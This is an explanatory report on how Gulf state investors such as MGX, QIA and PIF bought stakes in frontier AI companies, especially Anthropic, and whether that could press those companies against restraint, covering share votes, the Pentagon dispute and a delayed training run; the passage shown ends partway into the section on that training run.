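# Sovereign wealth funds and Gulf state capital in frontier AI companies

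## State-owned investors and what restraint means for an AI company

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned fund that invests public money in companies, property and other assets, often abroad. Since 2024, such funds from Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, along with companies close to those states' rulers, have bought shares in three of the companies that train the most capable AI models: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. Some of these investors also own or finance data centres where AI companies train and run their models. The governments behind these investments have their own reasons for wanting AI to grow quickly. If those reasons influence a company's decision about when to slow down, then pressure that looks commercial is partly political, and a remedy designed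 for commercial pressure may not work.

In 2008, 26 countries with sovereign wealth funds formed the International Working Group of Sovereign Wealth Funds and agreed on a voluntary code, the *Santiago Principles*, which set a common definition of these funds. Under that definition, a government owns the fund, the fund's investments include foreign financial assets, and it pursues financial objectives with liabilities that are at most loosely defined. A pension fund, by contrast, owes particular people particular payments and has to plan around them. The definition excludes government employees' pension funds altogether. Venture fund managers raise money from outside investors, buy into young companies, and normally have to hand back the proceeds after a fixed term of about ten years. A sovereign fund in its plain form has one owner and no closing date, so it can wait a long time for a return,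 and its goals depend heavily on the owner's.

That dependence worried the countries receiving the investment, and the code was partly a response to their concerns. It says funds should invest "without any intention or obligation to fulfill, directly or indirectly, any geopolitical agenda" of their governments. But the code weakens this commitment by allowing a fund to pursue non-financial aims if its investment policy discloses them, and by giving precedence to home-country law. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar were members of the working group, while Saudi Arabia was only an observer.

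### Who owns the investors, and who chairs them

Abu Dhabi is the capital and main oil producer of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and its ruler, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, is also the country's president. Its government owns all of Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of about $385 billion, according to Mubadala Capital's *A partner of choice*. The ruler appoints the whole board by decree, and Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the UAE's vice president, chairs it, as the newspaper Aletihad reported in 2026. In a self-assessment against the Santiago Principles, Mubadala (2022) stated that it bases investment decisions "solely on economic objectives". It also said there that its returns support the government's strategic aim of a diversified economy. The two statements are compatible, because diversifying is both an economic and a political objective for a state that depends on oil. This overlap is a good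 part of why the fund's motives are so hard to separate.

G42 is an Abu Dhabi company that develops AI and sells cloud computing. It is not a fund, but it has close ties to the state. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president, and Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, sits on its board.

MGX, the most active Gulf investor in AI, grew out of government policy. In January 2024 the president set up an Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which develops AI policy for Abu Dhabi. Seven weeks later the council announced MGX, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners (UAE Embassy, *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both the council and MGX. Al Mubarak is MGX's vice chairman, and the Abu Dhabi Media Office has also listed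 Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, as a director. The office published a statement from the first board meeting in which MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, described the goal as an AI-focused "investment powerhouse for Abu Dhabi".

The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026) calls MGX a "private investment firm", while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* (2026) calls it "state-owned". The disagreement probably comes from G42's stake. The best available detail on ownership is second-hand, from Ithildin's *MGX Fund Management Limited*, an anonymous web page that is a poor source for most other purposes. According to its summary of a 2025 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, ownership of MGX runs through Mubadala to the government on one side and through G42 on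 the other, each with a holding of between 50 and 75 percent. If the summary is right, each must own exactly half, since the two holdings cannot total more than 100 percent. The term "state-linked", meaning that a state or its rulers own, fund or direct the investor, is accurate either way.

Qatar's arrangement is simpler. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is a government body that invests the state's surpluses, about $580 billion. It answers to a council under the Amir, Qatar's head of state, who also appoints its board and chief executive. The Amir reshuffled the board by decree in 2026, and Sheikh Bandar bin Mohammed bin Saud Al Thani chairs it. Its members include the ministers of finance, energy and commerce (Doha News, 2026). QIA makes decisions "without political considerations", according to its *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* (2025), though its mandate includes helping to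 build a competitive economy at home.

Saudi Arabia's state investor is the Public Investment Fund (PIF), which Fortune (2025) put at $1 trillion. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs both PIF and Humain, an AI company he launched in May 2025. PIF owns Humain, which was to "operate and invest" across the AI industry, from data centres to models (PIF, 2025). PIF has since signed a non-binding plan for the state oil company Aramco to take a significant minority stake in Humain while PIF keeps the majority (Zawya).

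Kingdom Holding fits least well among these investors because it is not a sovereign wealth fund but the investment firm of Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, a member of the Saudi royal family. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) counted it among xAI's early Gulf backers, alongside QIA, but its behaviour is weak evidence of what the Saudi government wants.

Apart from that firm, the investors are chaired or supervised by people who also govern. A government could therefore steer an investment, but this doesn't show that any government has. A finance minister on a fund's board may only want a good return for the treasury.

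### MGX's first fund and the outsiders in it

Much of the money MGX now invests is not Abu Dhabi's. In mid-2026 it closed its first fund, MGX Fund I, with $49 billion in commitments against a target of $45 billion. By then the fund had invested in 14 companies. MGX described the investors only as institutions and private investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) lists sovereign funds from the region, pension funds from around the world and other large institutions. Abu Dhabi had long invested its own oil wealth abroad, and Dina saw the fund as a reversal, with the emirate raising money from others to invest alongside its own.

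Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and the firm is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Getting there means investing up to $10 billion a year, Quartz (2026) reported. (Abu Dhabi's financial centre also advertises more than $100 billion of AI capital. That is a separate number, and half of it is a single fund, as Dina (2026), in *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?*, pointed out.)

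Outside investors bring ordinary commercial pressure into a state vehicle. Pension funds that commit money to MGX expect it back with a profit, preferably soon. In October 2026 MGX's directors discussed using some existing holdings to give investors cash early, and in the same meeting they noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for possible stock market listings, according to Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026). A shareholder in that position has a financial reason to dislike anything that delays a listing or lowers a share price, as a university endowment would. The same investment can also serve state aims. Semafor took the size of the fund as a sign of Abu Dhabi's ambition to diversify its economy through AI, and The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi's MGX envisions $10 billion in annual spending on AI* wrote of turning oil wealth into "global technological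 influence".

### Restraint, and the pressure against it

Restraint here means a company's decision to delay, limit or forgo training, releasing or selling AI because of its risks. A delay caused by late chips or a poor product doesn't count. In practice a delay can have both kinds of cause, and a company that is behind schedule has an incentive to describe the delay as caution. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and released the model in stages until November. Anthropic had a first version of Claude in 2022 but kept it for research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up an AI race. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, on national security grounds.

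In the 2025 case, a company gave up sales in a way that suited its own government. States sometimes see restraint as in their interest, and push for it rather than for more and faster AI.

An AI company that exercises restraint loses sales, and perhaps its lead, as competitors carry on. Corporate and state pressure against restraint need different remedies. Corporate pressure comes from those competitors, customers, and investors who want returns, while state pressure comes from a government's aims, such as security, standing or economic development.

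Suppose each leading AI company would hold back a risky model for six months if it could be sure the others would too. If competition for customers and capital is what stops them, a legislature can impose the delay on every company in its territory, so that none falls behind a domestic rival. The companies might also agree on a standard among themselves, as far as competition law allows. If the obstacle is instead a government that wants the model before another government gets one, the two states would need a treaty, because no legislature has authority over both. Each state would gain by cheating, so they would also need a way to verify compliance, such as inspecting data centres. A government that is itself the source of the pressure may not even introduce a domestic law requiring the delay.

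A Gulf state's shareholding in an American company falls between these cases. American law can bind the company and limit what a foreign shareholder may do there. A rule that denies an investor a board seat works whether the investor wanted money or influence, but knowing the motive helps to predict whether the pressure will return in another form. An investor that only wanted returns can accept the lost seat or put its money elsewhere. A state that wanted an AI industry at home can still pursue one through a data centre agreement, a rival company or a conversation with the US government.

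Unfortunately, the two motives are hard to tell apart because they mostly lead to the same behaviour. By Hancock's figures, Saudi Arabia is aiming for AI to contribute 12 percent of its economic output by the end of the decade, and the UAE is aiming for 40 percent by 2031. A government with such a target wants AI companies to grow fast, and so does a fund with a stake in them. An investor's public statements don't help much either. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX, which holds shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, said its money for Anthropic would support safety research as well as computing capacity. That may be sincere, but MGX could easily have said it even if it were not.

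Cases where profit and state policy conflict reveal the most about a fund's motives. If a fund accepted a worse price in return for a data centre in its home country, or opposed a delay that would have protected the value of its shares, returns alone would not explain its decision well. The legal scholar Paul Rose raised a similar concern in *The Political and Governance Risks of Sovereign Wealth*, where he warned of funds that states manage as tools of economic nationalism and expected them to cause trouble for the home country as well as the host.

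### How an investor could affect a decision

An investor can influence a company in roughly four ways: through votes and board seats, the company's need for its next funding round, deals that tie the investment to something else, and access to information. In each case, a contract clause proves only that the investor could act. To show actual influence, a researcher would have to identify a decision about restraint that would have gone differently without the investor, which is difficult because companies seldom publish the options they rejected.

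**Votes and board seats.** Shares usually carry votes, and a large enough holding can bring a board seat or a veto over matters such as a sale of the company. A director could then argue against a delay, or help to replace the executive who proposed one. Under the Santiago Principles, which are meant to limit this influence, a fund's directors on a company's board owe their duties to all shareholders, and the fund should disclose in advance how it uses its votes. But the disclosure principle applies to listed companies, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private when Gulf investors first bought shares. QIA calls itself an "engaged and active shareholder". A company's charter and shareholder agreements would show whether an investor has these rights, and minutes, a recorded vote or a director's testimony would show whether it had used them. An investor with a passive stake has no board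 seat, access to technical information or part in decisions, so it cannot influence the company in this way. US rules on foreign investment give investors a reason to accept such terms.

Investors can influence a company without any formal rights if it needs more money from them. A company that spends far more than it earns must keep going back to investors, and its managers can guess what will please them. Managers may therefore reject a proposal to wait six months, even if no investor has ever mentioned safety. How strong the effect is depends on how easily the company could find the money elsewhere. MGX plans to invest $10 billion a year across everything it buys, which is less than a sixth of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in a single round in May 2026. On those numbers, no single Gulf investor looks indispensable to a company in such demand, though several together might be. One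 investor could matter more to a weaker company or in a worse market. A stock market listing gives a company another source of money. Good evidence of this influence would be an internal document in which managers weigh investors' reactions to a delay, funding that arrives only when the company meets a release date, or an investor that stays out of a round after the company has slowed down. A decision made close to a funding round would be weak evidence on its own, because fast-growing companies are nearly always either raising money or about to.

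**Deals tied to the investment.** A state can offer land, electricity, permits, government contracts, and a voice in negotiations over the export of advanced chips, which a pension fund can't. When these come with an investment, the company takes on commitments that are hard to reverse. Once it has promised to fill a data centre, idle machines cost money every day, and postponing a training run means breaking a promise to a government. These commitments are just as binding if the state's shares carry no votes, so a passive stake protects the company's independence less than it seems to. Evidence of such ties would include agreements that make the investment conditional on a site or a purchase, minimum payments and fixed dates, and officials who discuss the investment and the site or purchase in the same talks. The clearest evidence would be a company that wanted to pause and found that its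 commitments prevented it.

**Access to information.** Investors often receive financial reports, and large ones may get briefings on what a company is building. A state that also owns AI companies could use this knowledge to help them catch up, which would shrink any lead the company had hoped to use to proceed more cautiously. The concern is concrete at MGX, whose board includes the chief executive of G42, itself an AI developer. The Santiago Principles offer little protection, since their rule on privileged information is about funds that use government connections to compete with private firms, while the concern here is information passing from the company to the government. The first evidence of access would be information rights in the shareholder agreement, a seat for an observer at board meetings, or technical briefings for the investor's staff. Proving that the state used the information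 would be harder. It would take something like a product or a government decision that is hard to explain unless somebody had seen the company's plans, and even then a leak or a good guess might account for it.

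## Anthropic's decision to accept Gulf money

In July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a message to staff explaining why the company would take money from Gulf states. The message, which leaked within days, included his worry that the money would give those states influence over the company. Abu Dhabi had already bought a stake in Anthropic through a sale that the company did not run.

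### The sale of FTX's shares

In 2021 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid $500 million for about 8 percent of Anthropic. FTX went bankrupt the following year, and its administrators began selling its assets to repay customers. The Anthropic shares were among the most valuable of these assets. CoinDesk's *FTX to Sell $884M of Anthropic Shares to Two Dozen Institutional Investors* (2024) reported the main sale in March 2024. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment, a Mubadala company, which spent about $500 million, more than half the total. According to The Block, the trading firm Jane Street spent $100 million and funds managed by Fidelity spent $50 million.

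Saudi Arabia could not take part in the sale. Kurko (2025) wrote in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* that Anthropic had declined Saudi money on national security grounds, while The Block reported that FTX had ruled the Saudis out. Both relied on CNBC, and the two accounts are consistent if FTX's administrators ran the sale and Anthropic's executives had a say over the buyers.

None of the $884 million went to Anthropic, so the sale did not make the company dependent on Mubadala for cash. It does show roughly which Gulf investors Anthropic would accept in 2024. The company objected to Saudi Arabia but let an Abu Dhabi state fund become a shareholder. It is not obvious why national security would rule out Saudi Arabia and not Abu Dhabi, whose rulers also control their state's investment funds and have AI ambitions.

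### Amodei's message of July 2025

WIRED obtained a message that Amodei posted on Anthropic's internal Slack. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that he told staff the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He conceded that this would enrich "dictators" and called that a real downside.

Dario Amodei's case for accepting Gulf money began with the amount available. He estimated that the Middle East could invest $100 billion or more, over seven times what Anthropic raised in its next funding round. Nobody had offered Anthropic that sum, and OpenAI and xAI were seeking the same money.

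He then argued that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without this capital, though he did not say it would be impossible. The argument also depends on Anthropic's long-held belief, which many of its critics do not share, that the world is safer with a cautious company among the leaders because such a company can study the most capable models and has more say over industry norms and regulation. Readers who accept this will see Gulf money as a downside of doing safety work, while those who think Anthropic mostly adds another competitor to the race will think the money makes things worse.

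Amodei also distinguished between selling shares to Gulf states and building data centres there. He stood by Anthropic's earlier opposition to putting large training centres in the region. He was concerned about control of the supply chain, because an authoritarian government with advanced chips on its soil could use them for military advantage or to put pressure on democracies. The distinction is sound as far as it goes. A government can seize a data centre in its own territory or cut off the electricity, and owning shares in an American company gives it no such power. But the profits from shares can pay for data centres, and MGX invests in both.

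To keep investors from gaining leverage, Amodei wanted the investments to be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", which amounts to a passive stake. He did not think these terms would remove all leverage. An investor who might also join later rounds could acquire "some soft power", he wrote, making it a bit harder for the company to refuse other requests. For example, if such a fund asks for a data centre in its home country, refusing puts its next investment at risk, even though no contract connects the two.

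Amodei also feared that Anthropic might not get the largest sums "without agreeing to some of these other things". Making money conditional on concessions would go further than creating a vague sense of obligation. The message is good evidence that Anthropic's leadership took this kind of influence seriously, because Amodei was writing privately to his own staff and had every reason to play down the danger, though it isn't evidence that QIA or MGX has ever used such influence.

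Amodei's message ended by describing a "race to the bottom" in which companies gain an advantage over competitors by drawing closer to the Gulf. He would have preferred that none of them did so, but without a common position Anthropic was "stuck with it as an individual company". He saw no inconsistency in arguing for a rule that binds everyone and then, once the rule has failed, doing what everyone else does. Kurko noted that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined President Trump's Middle East tour that May, but nobody from Anthropic had.

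If Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic turned to state investors because its rivals had taken Gulf money and it feared falling behind them. No government demanded that it do so. Corporate pressure can therefore create an opening for state pressure later, which makes the two harder to separate.

### The purchases that followed

QIA invested first. In September 2025, less than two months after the leak, Anthropic named it as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round that valued the company at $183 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025).

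In February 2026, MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round with several other investors, at a valuation of $380 billion. Shortly before the announcement, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX planned to contribute hundreds of millions of dollars.

The $65 billion round followed in May, at a valuation of $965 billion. Governments outside the Gulf also invested, including Singapore, whose sovereign wealth fund GIC co-led the round. GIC's list of significant investors (GIC, 2026) includes MGX and Temasek, another Singaporean state investor. QIA is not on that list, but Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reported that it took part, perhaps with a smaller sum. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) focused more on the UAE, which now had more invested in private AI developers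 than any other Gulf state.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately, according to 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026). AP's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's valuation at that price at $1.5 trillion. MGX bought more shares in the offering, although shares sold to the public carry almost no control over the company. The shares closed the first day at $97.17, and an MGX spokesperson put the firm's unrealised gain at about $20 billion, as Varghese reported.

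### When MGX first became a shareholder

Accounts differ on whether MGX held a stake in Anthropic before February 2026. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) counted only the February and May rounds. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, called QIA the only known Middle Eastern backer before February, which overlooks the FTX sale. But Varghese wrote that MGX already held a stake when it co-led the February round, and Bloomberg described that investment as "adding to its commitment".

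The size of the gain supports Varghese. At the first day's closing price, Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion, or 4.6 times its February valuation and 1.8 times its May one. An investment of $1 billion in February would have gained at most $3.6 billion, and less after accounting for shares issued since. To make up the rest of the $20 billion gain, MGX would have had to put about $20 billion into the May round, twice the most it plans to invest in a year across all its companies. Either MGX invested several times more in February than Bloomberg's sources expected, or it already owned cheaper shares. The second is more likely, given the two reports of an earlier holding.

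The source of those shares is less clear. UAE Perspectives, a promotional site, describes MGX's investment as building on Mubadala's 2024 purchase. That could mean Mubadala passed its shares to MGX, or only that both investors come from Abu Dhabi.

Hussain Sajwani, a private property developer in Dubai, bought $50 million of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024 and now values them at $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. At the same rate of growth, Mubadala's $500 million would have become $30 billion. If MGX had taken over all of Mubadala's shares at their original cost, its gain would be well above $20 billion. But MGX may have received only some of them, paid a later price, or bought from another seller. If Mubadala has kept its shares, Abu Dhabi's largest profit on Anthropic comes from the FTX sale, which Anthropic did not run.

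### The critics' case

In October 2024, nine months before the message to staff, Amodei argued in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies must be able to "set the terms" on which powerful AI enters the world. Otherwise, he wrote, authoritarian states might overpower democracies or abuse their own people. He wanted a coalition of democracies to secure a lead in AI, partly by controlling the supply of chips, and then share the benefits with countries that joined it.

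A passive stake is compatible with the first reason, because a shareholder with a percent or two and no meaningful vote does not set terms. The second reason is harder to reconcile with the investments, because they make a government richer whatever rights come with the shares. Commentators noticed the conflict at once. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted the message with the company's reputation for putting safety first.

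The Intercept made the fullest case against the decision in June 2026, after Anthropic had published a policy paper urging democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments, especially China's. It noted that the UAE bans political parties and has no free press, and that the advocacy group Freedom House gives it 18 points out of 100 for freedom. It also described the record of MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon. Researchers and journalists have linked him and G42 to the surveillance of Emirati dissidents, including through ToTok, a messaging app. A former G42 engineer told WIRED that AI had analysed all of the app's calls and messages for activity the government considered suspicious. G42 declined to comment to The Intercept, and MGX did not respond.

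This matters more than a general complaint about monarchies because the person who chairs the investor also runs a security service, and AI surveillance is one of the abuses in China that Anthropic condemns in its own policy paper. The Intercept also found internet records suggesting that G42 and MGX had set up their systems so that staff could use Claude. Such records can show that an organisation has arranged access, but not what its staff do with the model.

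Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that Abu Dhabi's stake made Anthropic's opposition to authoritarianism look like "a cynical policy position". He supports limits on chip exports to China, but he suspects that AI companies talk about national security mainly to avoid regulation. The stake is weak evidence of cynicism, however, because someone who sincerely regarded China as the main danger and the UAE as a difficult partner of the United States might have made the same choice. Tokson's criticism is stronger if he means that Anthropic describes its principle too broadly, since the company could say that it opposes the Chinese government's use of AI but accepts money from other authoritarian states.

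The Intercept wrote that MGX's influence was probably limited because it had bought late and its stake was likely small. MGX seems to have bought earlier than The Intercept thought, but its stake is small. It owns less than 2 percent of Anthropic unless it paid more than $15 billion for its shares.

Anthropic has said little in reply to the criticism. It declined to comment to The Intercept. In 2025 a spokesperson told Benzinga that the company believes in sharing the benefits of AI and serves the Middle East commercially, in line with its usage policy. That reply addressed Anthropic's customers rather than its shareholders, who were the subject of the criticism. Amodei defended the decision more fully in his message to staff, but he treated the charge of hypocrisy mostly as a "Comms Headache", a public relations problem caused by commentators who did not understand the issues.

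### Whether the argument would justify any investor

The argument about staying at the frontier doesn't by itself rule out any investor. If staying there matters enough, and more capital helps, then Anthropic should accept money from PIF or a Chinese state fund. Anthropic plainly doesn't believe this. In September 2025, the month it announced QIA's investment, it also stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership. Anthropic must therefore be using some further principle to rule investors out.

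The "purely financial" condition can't be that principle, because any state could accept a passive stake. US foreign policy explains more, because Qatar and the UAE are American partners and China is a rival. But Saudi Arabia is also a partner, and Anthropic refused its money in 2024. A company that accepted money only from US partners would also be letting the government of the day decide whose money it could take, which is a different standard from the one in Amodei's essay.

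A better version of the argument would weigh what each investor adds against its drawbacks. The benefit depends on whether Anthropic could have raised the same money elsewhere. In July 2025 that was uncertain, and Amodei could reasonably want another source of capital. The uncertainty shrank as investors competed to invest. If MGX put less than $1 billion into the February round, it supplied under a thirtieth of the total. By November, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Gulf News, investors had ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic was offering. Investors often ask for more than they expect to get, so real demand was lower. Even so, Anthropic could almost certainly have sold MGX's portion to somebody else, so the need to stay at the frontier does little to justify that last sale.

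Amodei could answer that refusing would achieve little, because MGX also owns shares in OpenAI and xAI, and money that Anthropic turned away might have gone to them. This is a fair point about any single investment, but every company in a race to the bottom can make the same argument, and can make it about any investor.

One drawback of the decision is the $20 billion gain. It is about a twentieth of the $385 billion that Mubadala manages, so it will not transform Abu Dhabi's finances, but it is twice MGX's planned annual spending on AI. The other drawback is the soft power that Amodei predicted, though the stock market listing has probably reduced it.

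Amodei's refusal to build training centres in the Gulf is the most useful limit in the message, because outsiders can check it. If Anthropic reversed that position while negotiating with a Gulf fund, the first explanation to consider would be the soft power that he himself described.

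## Anthropic's share votes, Pentagon dispute and delayed training run

By the time Anthropic listed in November 2026, its founders had made other shareholders' votes, including MGX's, almost powerless. A Gulf shareholder's main remaining source of influence was the company's need for money, and two decisions from 2026 give some idea of how strong that influence was. Anthropic kept its limits on military and surveillance use of its models even though the US government punished it for doing so, and it postponed training its next model.

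### Who votes

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock, which separate voting rights from rights to a share of the profits. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed two days before trading began, contains the same terms.

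| Class | Holders | Vote | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One vote per share, together 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders' holding company | A single share with 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A single share that elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
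| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote covers most questions that come before shareholders. It fills only three of the seven board seats, as Zinner (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The trust fills the other four.

An investor with 2 percent of the Class A shares has about 1 percent of the general vote, because those shares together carry 49.9 percent of it. That 1 percent can't change a result, since the founders' single share outvotes all the Class A shares combined. The general vote also fills only three seats, so the investor has no say over the board's majority. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a passage of the filing in which Anthropic told buyers that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

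However, Lichtenberg explained that if most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow the split among the Class A holders. The Class A holders would then decide the question, and the investor's 2 percent of Class A would be worth 2 percent of the whole general vote. The Class F share also disappears once fewer than three of the founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. That might matter to a patient fund, but the fund would still need many other shareholders on its side, and the trust would still choose most of the board.

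MGX's own figures are probably close to the example. According to Zinner's reading of the final prospectus, Amazon holds 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4 percent, all of it in Class N. Anthropic has put about another 5 percent, also Class N, into its own charitable fund. About a third of the stock therefore has no vote, and any voting holding is a larger share of the voting stock than of the whole company. If MGX had as much as 2 percent of the whole company, all in Class A, it would have about 3 percent of that class and 1.5 percent of the general vote. Its real stake is probably smaller.

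The founders' own shares matter more. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares on top of the joint Class F share, according to Lichtenberg. At the offer price of $83, those shares are worth about $20 billion per founder, roughly as much as MGX's paper gain on Anthropic. The people best placed to order a delay therefore stand to lose a lot if the share price falls, which gives them a motive to avoid one even without pressure from outside investors. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which weakens the personal motive, although a founder with plans for the money may still care how much there is.

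### The trust and the duty to balance

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help keep it to its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who belongs to a group of scientists that advises the government on national security. A fifth seat is empty. The trustees appoint their own successors, so shareholders cannot take over the trust by buying stock.

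It is less clear that the trust would insist on restraint. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it. If so, the founders make the final decision on restraint as long as enough of them stay and agree.

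Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects. A director who votes for an expensive delay can cite that duty as a justification. However, the duty doesn't require any particular delay, and directors who wanted to press ahead could probably satisfy it too.

Shareholders don't normally vote on whether to start a training run. Executives decide, and the board can replace them. A Gulf fund therefore has almost no way to influence Anthropic through votes or board seats, and neither does Amazon, which has invested far more. A state can still put pressure on the company in other ways.

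### The Pentagon's demand

Claude was already running on classified government networks when the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pressed Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused two uses, domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This counts as restraint in the sense used here because the company gave up sales over the risks of its models.

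President Trump announced in February that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems.

AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a software vendor's analysis of filings and court records, reports that Anthropic received the designation letter on 4 March and that a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction against the government on 26 March. It also reports that the same court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government's actions "constituted unlawful retaliation in violation of the First Amendment", which protects free speech, and that the government should have given the company a hearing before it acted but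 did not.

The dispute continued over a separate designation, which the government had made under a law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing. Anthropic challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington, where a divided panel upheld it in September. By late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case and was warning prospective shareholders that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" whoever won.

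### What the investors did

The Gulf investors kept buying shares in Anthropic during its dispute with the Pentagon. MGX co-led the $30 billion round that closed on 12 February, two weeks before Anthropic published its refusal. MGX may not have known then how badly the talks would go, but it knew by the next round. That round closed on 28 May, nine days after the Washington appeals court heard arguments, and both MGX and QIA took part. MGX bought again in November, after Anthropic had lost before the appeals panel.

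American investors behaved similarly. Amazon invested $5 billion on 20 April, less than seven weeks after the designation letter, and another $5 billion in the May round. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and May.

Revenue growth is enough to explain why investors bought. Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, rose from $14 billion in February to $47 billion in May, according to company statements that AllMind collected. The loss of federal contracts was small compared with that growth, so an investor who cared only about returns had good reason to buy.

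Neither MGX nor QIA appears to have taken a side in public, and their silence is hard to interpret. Openly backing Anthropic would have annoyed Washington, which the UAE and Qatar depend on for security and advanced chips, and backing the Pentagon would have annoyed a company the funds wanted to invest in. But a fund with purely financial aims would also have kept quiet, since it had nothing to gain by speaking. What the funds told Amodei in private, if anything, is unknown.

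Abu Dhabi's purchase in the May round is weak evidence that it wasn't using its AI investments mainly to please the Trump administration. Anthropic was then in open conflict with the administration, so Abu Dhabi could have stayed out if pleasing the administration had been its main aim. But so many American investors were buying at the same time that its purchase can't have looked like much of a provocation.

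No investor is known to have made Anthropic back down, and the company still held to its two refusals when it listed. The timing was convenient, though, because Anthropic had $30 billion in new funding when it refused.

### State pressure without shares

The US government did all this without owning a share, as a customer that could stop buying and discourage others from buying. A few months later, on 12 June, it used another power and directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, models the company had launched three days earlier. Anthropic disputed the reasons but disabled both models for every customer until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Mythos 5 then returned only for a set of US organisations.

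In February the government was punishing Anthropic for limiting what its models could do, and by June it was ordering the company to limit who could use them. The June order favored restraint, at least in that it gave fewer people access to a powerful model. The government's aims had not necessarily changed, since a government that wants a capable AI for its own forces may well want to keep that AI away from foreigners.

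Turning down Gulf money would not have protected Anthropic from any of this. The US government has more power over the company than any shareholder does, and Nolan noted that the prospectus lists nationalisation among the political risks. Abu Dhabi cannot take Claude off the American market or put Anthropic on a US blacklist, so it has to rely on what it can offer or withhold, mostly capital, sites and custom. Shares therefore matter more to a foreign state than to the United States, even though they carry little power in this case.

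### The delayed training run

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress in AI, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up with what the models could do. On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he proposed legislation and announced that the company had already slowed down a little on its own.

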